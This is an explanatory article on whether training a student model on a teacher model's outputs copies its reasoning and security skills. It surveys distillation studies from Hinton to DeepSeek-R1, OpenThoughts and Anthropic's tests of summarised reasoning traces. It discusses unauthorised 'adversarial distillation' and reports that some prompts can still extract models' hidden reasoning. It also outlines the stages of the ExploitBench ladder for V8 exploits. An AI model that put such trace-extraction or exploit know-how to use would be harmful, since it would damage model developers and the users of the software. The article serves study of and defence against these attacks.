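# Does copying a model's outputs also copy its reasoning and security skills?

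## What is copied when one model is trained on another's outputs?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The student usually starts as a working model that has already trained on much of the public internet, called the base model. A skill that the student shows after distillation may therefore be one the base model already had.

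Developers routinely distil their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which turned its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download. Most of the controversy concerns developers who train on a competitor's model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a stronger definition of distillation than the one above. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) describes a process by which the second model learns to replicate the first one's knowledge and capabilities. That may be true, but the definition assumes an answer to the question of what is copied.

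The term goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their large "teacher" network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits. A smaller "student" network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's outputs. When the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. So a student can learn from a teacher's outputs an ability that no single example contains. It is less clear whether language models do the same, partly because the student usually gets much less information from the teacher's outputs.

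### The training step

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. A developer sends a long list of prompts to the teacher, collects the replies, and stores each prompt with its reply. The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes it more likely to produce those replies, token by token. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

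loss = − Σ log P(reply token | prompt, earlier tokens of the reply)

The sum runs over every token of every reply, and P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token that the student predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, one given a 74% chance adds 0.3, and one given a 13.5% chance adds 2.0. Training gradually adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's tokens become more probable. The formula doesn't account for whether the reply is correct or which of its tokens mattered.

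The student also learns to predict each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, never from its own, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it will have to do once it generates text by itself. In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, a model makes its own attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RL needs no text from a teacher, although a teacher can serve as the checker.

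### What the student gets to see

"Outputs" can mean several things, and experiments that use different kinds are hard to compare. Hinton and colleagues gave their student the teacher's full set of probabilities. For a language model, that would be the probability of every possible token at each position. They also raised a setting called temperature, which flattens the probabilities, so that the very small ones would count for more. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies that distil their own models can use internal data like this, while outsiders often have only the finished text.

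Finished text contains one token sampled from the teacher's probabilities at each position. With enough samples, the student could in principle learn those probabilities, because its average loss over many replies is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. But one reply holds far less information than the probabilities behind it, and the teacher's rarer options hardly ever appear.

How much text the student gets also varies. It may get only the final answer, such as the number at the end of a maths problem, and have to work out the steps itself. Or it may get a reasoning trace, the full step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Many models now hide their traces and show users the answer with a brief reasoning summary, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) point out. A summary can state the idea that worked and leave out the arithmetic and the failed attempts. CNAS reports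 that some prompts can still get American models to reveal their traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) has a section on why protecting the exact traces matters for cyber safety.

When the teacher works as an agent, the student can train on the record of its tool use. This record includes the teacher's commands and edits, along with the machine's responses, such as compiler errors, crash reports and failed tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists agentic coding and tool use among the common targets of unauthorised copying, and describes the aim as transferring "full-task solving behavior" as well as reasoning. Tool-use records may be the most useful kind of text for security work, because so much of the job is reacting to what a program does.

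A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, with the scores used as rewards in RL. Grades give the student nothing to imitate, so a student that learned only from them could gain skill from a teacher without sounding like it. CNAS points out that the value of a teacher's grades depends on the task. Any program can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether someone has moved an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable grader.

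### What a falling loss can hide

A student model's mean loss can fall sharply even if it learns none of the decisive steps in a reasoning trace. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, of which 950 are routine phrasing and 50 are decisive steps, where the writer picks the right method or works out the value on which everything later depends. Every token starts at a loss of 2.0. If training improves only the phrasing, to 0.3, the total falls from 2,000 to 950 × 0.3 + 50 × 2.0 = 385, and the mean falls by 81%, from 2.0 to 0.385. If training instead improves only the 50 decisive steps, to 0.3, the mean falls to just 1.915, and the student looks as if it has hardly trained.

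In real traces, the loss is also spread unevenly across tokens. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured this loss token by token in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. About 55% of tokens in the traces of one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had a loss below 0.1 before any training, and about 75% did afterwards.

The same researchers also compared two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They collected traces from both on the same roughly 500,000 maths problems, kept only those that ended in the right answer, and trained four base models on each teacher's traces. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's traces and at around 0.6 on gpt-oss-120b's. The students trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces nevertheless did better on average across five maths benchmarks, by about five points for three of the base models and by 21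 points for Llama3.1-8B (50.5% against 29.5%). Li and colleagues attribute the difference in loss to the larger share of routine tokens in DeepSeek-R1's traces, which lower the average. Because the comparison is between two sets of text, one more predictable than the other, it shows that loss is a poor guide to which teacher to use, but not that loss can keep falling within a single run while skill stays the same.

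There is a good argument that a student cannot keep lowering its loss for long without acquiring the skill. Once the 950 routine tokens in the example are down to a loss of 0.05 each, they add 47.5 to the total and the decisive ones add 100, so about two thirds of the remaining loss comes from the decisive steps. The student could get those steps right from memory on a problem it has already seen. On a new problem, it can only give a high probability to the correct value of an integral, or to the correct position in a program's memory, by doing something equivalent to working it out. With enough varied problems, acquiring the skill therefore becomes the main way left to lower the loss. Much the same reasoning explains why models trained only to predict text can do arithmetic at all. The argument does not establish how many problems are enough, or whether a small student has the capacity to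 learn the skill.

Li and colleagues' measurements give it some support. On what they call key reasoning tokens, the loss fell from 3.5 to 1.5 with DeepSeek-R1's traces and from 4.1 to 1.8 with gpt-oss-120b's. So the extreme case in the example, where the decisive steps do not improve at all, did not happen. But the measurements come from the training traces themselves, where memorization can lower the loss. The key tokens are also words like "Perhaps", "Thus" and "Wait". A student that has learned when to write "Thus" may have learned when a conclusion follows, or only where the word usually appears.

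A token can also be hard to predict without mattering much to the reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) popularised the idea of "forking tokens", the minority of places in a trace where the text could easily go several ways, and presented them as the points that steer the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) then found that fewer than 10% of such high-uncertainty tokens had a planning role. Many of the others only varied the wording or the layout of a calculation.

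Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, used a more direct test. They took a correct solution, replaced one token with the model's second choice and then with its third, and let the model finish the solution each time. If both versions ended in a wrong answer, they counted the token as critical. Fewer than 12% of tokens were critical. Training Qwen2.5-7B on all the tokens of its own correct solutions raised its average score on eleven maths benchmarks from 48.3% to 52.8%. Training on the critical tokens alone raised it to 59.2%. The advantage was smaller for other models, and only half a percentage point for Llama3.1-8B.

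Another experiment used solutions from a different model, which is distillation in the strict sense. OLMo2-7B scored 4.7 points lower when trained on all the tokens of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions than when trained on its own solutions. Training only on the 15% of tokens that a scoring method rated most important recovered 4.8 points. This suggests that the useful part of a teacher's text is small but learnable, and that much of ordinary SFT is training on the rest.

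The Qwen model gained 4.5 points from ordinary SFT on its own solutions, without a teacher. Some of what looks like copied skill in a distillation experiment may therefore be the base model getting better at using what it already had.

### Three versions of the claim

People who disagree about whether copying works often mean different things by "copying". One claim is that the student model copies only style, meaning tone, format and phrasing. If so, readers may prefer its replies and its loss will fall, but its scores on new tasks won't change when the grading ignores how answers are written. Early imitation experiments in 2023 suggested this.

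Another claim is that the student gains skill on the kind of task it copied. Testing this requires new problems of the same kind, since the ones it trained on would only test memory. A student that does better on new problems may only be solving them more reliably than the base model, or may be solving some that the base model never could. Researchers probe this difference with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

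The most ambitious claim is that the skill carries over to tasks the teacher's replies didn't cover. Whether it does depends on how different those tasks are from the training data. Ruan and colleagues trained models only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and most of the models also improved on olympiad questions. Those questions are harder, but they are still mathematics. Breaking into a web browser is much less similar to the maths traces, and a student model could easily improve at olympiad questions without learning to hack a browser.

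To tell these claims apart, an experimenter needs copies of the same base model trained with and without the teacher's text, and ideally a third copy trained on correct solutions from another source. Academic groups can do this with small models, but nobody outside the companies can do it with the commercial models at the centre of the accusations. CNAS, which has no doubt that unauthorised distillation is a serious threat, acknowledges that analysts lack the base models and training data, and that the necessary training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

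### Security work as a test

Finding and exploiting a software flaw takes several kinds of reasoning. Someone has to read unfamiliar code and notice the assumptions it relies on, for instance that an object will still have the same type when the program uses it again. They then look for an input that breaks the assumption. Next, they build an exploit, an input or piece of code that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised control or access. This usually means running it, watching it fail, inspecting the program's memory and trying again many times.

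Exploit writing appeals to researchers because a machine can check the result. An exploit that fails to take control of the program gets no credit, however confident and well organised the explanation, so style doesn't affect the score. A claim to have found a flaw is harder to check unless it comes with an input that triggers the flaw.

The most relevant benchmark here is *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). It consists of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome, all reported in 2024 or later. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the code change that fixed it, but no working example of an attack. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model builds exploits, and gives little evidence of whether it could have found the flaws. Each model gets up to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, and V8's usual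 defences stay on.

Progress counts in 16 steps, or flags, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers:

- The model's code reaches the faulty part of V8 (two flags). They regard this as mostly an exercise in reading the fix.
- It triggers the flaw, so that the vulnerable version misbehaves and the repaired one does not (three flags).
- It gains controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off area meant to contain such damage (four flags).
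- It gets out of the sandbox, learns where things sit in memory, and can read and write anywhere in the process (five flags).
- It redirects the program to an address of the grader's choosing and finally runs code of its own (two flags).

The benchmark grades exploits without using an AI model. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader writes a random number to a fresh location and checks whether the exploit returns it. Lee and Brumley argue that each stage calls for different reasoning and technical skill, which makes the ladder useful for studying distillation, because a student might learn the lower stages from its teacher but not the upper ones. When they ran the benchmark in May 2026, publicly available models routinely triggered crashes but almost never reached the last stage.

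Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, plots a headline score, the average fraction of flags that a model reaches. A model that triggered every flaw but went no further would reach five of the 16 flags and score about 31% without building a working exploit.

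## Why did early copies seem to learn only style?

An early attempt to copy commercial language systems worked very well. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a separate student model on each service's German translations. The copies scored almost as high as the originals on BLEU, which measures how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's: 31.5 against 32.0 for Google, 32.4 against 32.9 for Bing, and 27.6 against 27.8 for Systran. From Nepali to English, the copy of Google's service scored 22.0 against the original's 22.1, while the best public system scored 15.1. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the English–German data could cost as little as $10.

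These students started from random weights and were trained only on finished text, so everything they learned about translation came from their teachers' outputs. They also worked well on text unlike their training data. On transcripts of TED talks, the German copies scored at most 0.9 BLEU below the originals. So a student can learn a real skill from finished text, but translation is a single task, each training example shows the whole task, and the students had millions of examples.

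Three years later, developers tried to copy a general-purpose chatbot with far less data. Two of the best-known copies were Alpaca, which was trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna, which was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Vicuna's developers estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that companies like OpenAI would soon lose their technical advantage. Wallace and Song, who had copied the translation services, were among the researchers who decided to test that conclusion.

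### Copying ChatGPT

The best-known negative finding about distillation comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). They trained copies on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT outputs that were already public. These outputs came from about 50,000 conversations on ShareGPT (a site where users posted their chats), about 27,000 answers in a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the messaging service Discord.

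About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends.

Gudibande and colleagues tested the copies on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions that Wikipedia can answer). The copies did no better than their base models on any of them, and training on more ChatGPT data didn't help. On Natural Questions, the 7B model's score fell from 17% to 10% and the 13B model's from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

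The copies did learn ChatGPT's way of writing. The researchers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also measured how closely a second ChatGPT answer resembled the first, as a practical ceiling on similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | Copy, 20M tokens | Copy, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
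| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens. By 150 million, the copies' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form nearly as much as ChatGPT's own answers resembled one another. The copies had also picked up some of its caution and become less toxic.

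Imitation worked better in a narrower experiment. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, then trained the LLaMA models only on that set. The 7B model's score rose from 17% to 22%, closing about a third of the gap to ChatGPT, and the 13B model's rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two thirds. They concluded that copying one behaviour is far more practical than copying everything a chatbot can do, which fits the translation results.

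But the 6,000 examples probably didn't contain many of the facts the test asked for. More plausibly, the base model already knew many of the answers, and the training taught it to give them in the brief form the test accepts. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that has learned to chat may lose marks for a correct answer phrased differently. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falls in score to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Some of the drop from 17% to 10% may therefore reflect a change of style rather than a loss of knowledge.

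### Why the raters were misled

The raters were partly right. The base models often failed to follow instructions at all, while the copies stayed on task. Readers notice that improvement immediately, but factual mistakes are much harder to notice. When asked how one family of learning algorithms, actor-critic methods, improves on an older one called REINFORCE, the best copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did. It also stated that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, but a crowd worker was unlikely to know that.

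Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated the effect of tone by instructing several models to answer either cautiously or assertively. They checked a sample of the answers for errors and compared their findings with those of crowd workers. The workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this doesn't establish which influenced the other. ChatGPT's copies used an authoritative tone in 98% of their answers, so their ratings could easily have benefited from this effect.

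Length has a similar effect. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, varying the length of the answers and the number of planted errors. Crowd workers chose between pairs of answers, and Wu and Aji converted their choices into chess-style Elo ratings. Answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors scored 1025, while correct answers of about 50 words scored 970. This gap implies that the longer, wrong answer would win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Raters with master's degrees scored the short correct answers higher (1029 against 892), as did GPT-4 (1096 against 861). However, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones.

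### Was the gap in the base model?

Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores, while adding more ChatGPT data soon stopped improving either. They concluded that the copies lacked what ChatGPT had learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Their imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, and they thought it unreasonable to expect so little text to supply what was missing. On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

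In the same month, a group led from Meta named this idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. The group fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, mostly from question-and-answer forums and their own writing. This was not distillation, but if the hypothesis were true, distillation would teach a model little except format.

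Crowd workers found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They also generally preferred LIMA's answers to those of a 65B version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. In a separate test, training a 7B model on up to 16 times more data did not improve the quality of its answers. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in test dialogues from 45.2% to 76.1%, which Zhou and colleagues took as a sign that the model already had the ability to converse.

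An obvious problem with this evidence is that it relies on the kinds of judges that Gudibande and colleagues had found to be impressed by style. Crowd workers and GPT-4 judged the comparisons with GPT-4 and Alpaca, and the plateau with more data appeared in grades from ChatGPT. If judges mostly reward format, quality will appear to stop improving as soon as the format is right.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 solved school maths problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time. On questions that require combining several facts, however, GPT-4o favoured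 the more accurate model.

Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 maths examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. LIMA's hypothesis seems roughly right about format but wrong about performance on reasoning tasks. A defender could reply that the maths examples only helped Llama-3 use an ability it already had, which Raghavendra and colleagues accept is possible. The question is hard to settle partly because, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out, the original statement left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so supporters and critics could each pick a meaning that suited them.

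### Orca's reply

Within weeks, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft challenged Gudibande and colleagues more directly. *Orca* (2023) argued that earlier copies had failed because a bare answer gives the student model little to learn from. The Microsoft team therefore told the teacher models to explain their answers, for example by thinking step by step and justifying each one. They collected about five million such replies from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, and trained LLaMA 13B on the ChatGPT replies first and then on the GPT-4 replies.

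On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, compared with 48.9% for ChatGPT and 23.3% for Vicuna-13B, a copy built on the same base model. On AGIEval, which draws on exams such as the SAT and the American law school admission test, Orca scored 41.7%, compared with 47.2% for ChatGPT and 29.3% for Vicuna. Both tests were multiple-choice in this comparison, so a confident tone could not have raised Orca's scores. GPT-4, the stronger of Orca's two teachers, was still far ahead, scoring 67.4% on Big-Bench Hard and 62.0% on AGIEval.

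The cause of the improvement is less clear. Orca's training differed from Vicuna's in the teachers, the prompts, the amount of data and the presence of explanations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Many of Orca's prompts came from an existing collection of language tasks that resemble benchmark questions, which may also have helped. Training on chat data like Vicuna's had made Gudibande's copies score below their own base models on some tests, so part of Orca's lead may come from avoiding that damage.

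The two papers conflict less than their titles and reputations suggest. Gudibande and colleagues had written that broad copying would need an enormous dataset, more diverse and of higher quality than any then available. Orca's dataset had roughly 70 times as many examples as theirs. Orca undermined the stronger conclusion many readers drew, that imitation could not improve reasoning at all. Later work with long reasoning traces went much further.

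### Which findings were of their time

The early copies failed to improve at coding and problem solving because they were trained on ordinary chat replies, most of which contained little worked reasoning, and their base models were small and weak by later standards. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used the teacher's judgments as rewards for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' comparison of two teachers showed that the same kind of supervised fine-tuning can raise maths scores considerably when the reasoning text is better.

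The finding about facts has held up better, though in a narrower form. A student model can't learn an arbitrary fact, such as who won a prize last year, from text that neither states nor implies it. Training on the teacher's full probabilities is a partial exception. Hinton's student model learned to recognise a 3 that way, and *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) cites work in which such probabilities transferred memorised associations to a student that had never been directly trained on them.

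In their own experiments, Tang and Yang found that a student model gained maths skill from its teacher but not new facts. They used on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Learning from a teacher that was good at maths raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on new competition problems from 17.41% to 23.88%. Learning from a teacher that knew 84.55% of a set of facts from 2026 left the student's score slightly lower, at 9.64% compared with 11.25% before, even though the training used the same questions as the test.

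The cause was the training objective. The usual objective for this method, reverse KL, weights each token by the probability that the student gives it. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001. The term for that answer is then 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.99), or about −0.007, so training barely raises the student's probability for it. Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probability instead, and the corresponding term is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.001), or about 6.8. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL in a test with invented facts, recall rose from 11% to 54% in one student and from 33% to 94% in another. Supervised fine-tuning behaves like forward KL in this respect, so a copy can learn facts in its training data.

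Even forward KL can favour reasoning over facts when the student already knows a lot. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model that had already read four trillion tokens. Matching a teacher's probabilities improved the model's reasoning, but it recalled fewer facts than it did after ordinary training on the same text. By that stage the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain about and only 5% of those it was least certain about. The teacher therefore gave weak guidance on most of what the student still had to learn.

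Training a student on new facts can also make it less accurate. Gudibande and colleagues had warned that a student trained to state things it doesn't know may learn to guess. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reported that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and make more false statements once they have learned them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones. Accuracy stayed level when the researchers left the new facts out. This suggests that copying may improve how a student approaches a security problem more than what it knows about a particular program's internals, though an agent that can read the source code may be able to look those up.

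Style also continued to sway judges after the early copies. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, adjusted their rankings for length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. This was a statistical adjustment, not an experiment, and longer answers may sometimes be better.

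In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) avoided that problem by giving five AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

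## How much more does a student learn from the teacher's full reasoning?

Judges' taste in formatting doesn't matter when a problem has one right answer that a program can check. From January 2025, researchers trained student models on long reasoning traces for such problems, mostly in maths and programming. These models improved far more than the 2023 copies of ChatGPT had.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

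The traces came from a new type of teacher, the reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, describes how a Chinese company built one. DeepSeek took its base model and applied RL without first showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded each attempt, mainly for a correct final answer. Training then compared each reward with those of the other attempts:

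advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Without being told how to reason, the model began to write longer attempts, check its work and try other approaches. Its score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This version often mixed English and Chinese in one trace. After more fine-tuning and RL to make it readable and more broadly useful, the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8%.

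DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. Four of the students came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two came from Meta's Llama family, with 8 and 70 billion. The students received SFT but no RL.

To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek also trained the 32B Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, coding and science problems. That version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled version of the same base model scored 72.6%. The distilled model also scored higher on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming (57.2% against 40.2%), and on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science (62.1% against 55.0%).

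So the 32B model learned more from a stronger model's traces than from its own practice. But it reached 47.0% without a teacher, so distillation doesn't account for all of the 72.6%. RL results also depend on how skilfully and how long a developer runs the training, so another team might exceed 47.0%. The distilled model benefited indirectly from the computing used to train its much larger teacher.

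RL can also improve a model after distillation. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) compared small reasoning models on 12 benchmarks. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model averaged 42.9%, while versions that two other groups had trained further with RL averaged 52.9% and 51.6%.

### A thousand traces or a million

Two papers soon argued that a student needs very few traces. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 1,000 problems with traces from Google's Gemini, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. *LIMO* (Ye et al., 2025) got a similar result from 817 examples and proposed that a model that already learned the necessary mathematics in pretraining needs only a few well-chosen demonstrations of how to use it. LIMA's hypothesis was similar, but it concerned chat format instead of reasoning.

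Smaller students need many more examples. The OpenThoughts project, an open effort to build training data for reasoning models, released a series of 7B models, and Guha and colleagues' figures show how they improved:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| About 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

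The 32B model in *s1* gained 23 points on AIME 2024 from 1,000 traces, while the 7B model gained nothing from 17,000. The comparison is rough because an AIME year has only 30 problems and the two sets of traces differed, but it fits the idea that a short demonstration works when the student can nearly do the task already. The table doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity. In the last step, the project added only a fifth more data but also changed the questions and the teacher, and the AIME 2025 score rose by almost 15 points.

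Guha and colleagues found those changes by running more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each, they varied one step in making the dataset, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7B model. Choosing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times was an effective way to get more data. Surprisingly, none of their methods for filtering out bad answers helped significantly.

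Their experiments also show that training on reasoning traces from one subject sometimes raises a student's scores in another subject a great deal and sometimes lowers them. Before training, the student averaged about 46% on the maths benchmarks, 29% on science and 17% on coding. After training on traces for the best set of maths questions, it scored 58.8% on maths and 45.6% on science, but only 12.4% on coding. The best set of coding questions raised coding to 27.5% and science to 40.7%, and barely changed maths. The fall in coding may partly reflect answers that were in the wrong form or ran too long, but a developer who wanted the student to code well would still have had to include coding questions.

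### Why the best model may be a worse teacher

Guha and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for most of their experiments, then switched to QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmarks used to test the students, but its students did better than DeepSeek-R1's. The 7B model trained on 1.2 million QwQ-32B traces averaged 55.3% across the 12 benchmarks, 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model, although the two started from different versions of Qwen.

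Newer teachers show the same pattern. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces each from Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B. The two teachers answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but gpt-oss-120B's traces were about half as long. Its students did better in six of seven pairs of training runs and tied in the other. For example, an 8B Llama model scored 70.4% after learning from gpt-oss-120B and 65.7% after learning from the larger Qwen model. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-120B taught maths better than DeepSeek-R1.

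Length probably accounts for some of the difference. Griot and colleagues cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens, and up to 15.4% of the answers from students trained on full traces hit that limit, most often when a small student had learned from the wordier teacher. A student that has learned to reason at length but can't reach a conclusion gets no credit for its unfinished answers.

A strong teacher may also leave too much of its reasoning unwritten. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student succeeded on 41.5% of test tasks when its teacher had a reduced allowance for thinking, but on only 24.4% when the teacher had a larger one. The larger allowance didn't make the visible traces longer. The researchers suspect that the teacher reasoned more internally and wrote down a condensed version,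 which gave the student less to learn from, but they didn't test this directly.

### Full, shortened and missing reasoning

Griot and colleagues also measured how much less a student learns from a shortened trace than from a full one. They had two other language models rewrite each trace, keeping the essential steps and the answer, which cut the text to 9–21% of its original length. They then trained students on full traces, shortened traces or answers alone, and tested them on questions in maths, science, medicine and common sense.

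Full traces produced the most accurate student in every configuration. With the Qwen teacher and fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, a 9B student scored 86.2% after training on full traces, 83.0% on traces shortened by the milder of the two rewrites, and 78.1% on answers alone. The shortened traces kept about 60% of the gain from full traces over answers alone. The figure was about 45% for the 8B Llama student and about 84% for a 0.8B student. The shortened traces also made training two to almost eight times faster.

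Cutting a trace off is a poor way to shorten it, and may teach the student to stop its own reasoning partway. When Griot and colleagues cut each trace to the length of the shorter rewrite, keeping only the opening, the smaller students usually did worse than with the rewrite, even though their training loss was lower. Truncation hurt the web agents more. Their success rate was 33.6% with no reasoning in the training data, but 31.0% when the researchers cut each block of reasoning at 500 characters and 26.8% at 250.

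### Anthropic's comparison

Companies that hide their models' full reasoning are relying on students learning less from a condensed version. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new protections have cut the data collected by unauthorised distillers by around 90% to 99%. To test how much the hidden text helps a student, the company trained one student on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised traces. It tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software projects, which the model must fix by changing the code.

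The student with full traces solved 80.4% of the tasks and the student with summaries 71.8%, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation") on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Their teacher, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which takes the figure from Anthropic's documentation. If the tests used similar settings, the student with full traces scored about 8 points below its teacher and the student with summaries about 17 points below.

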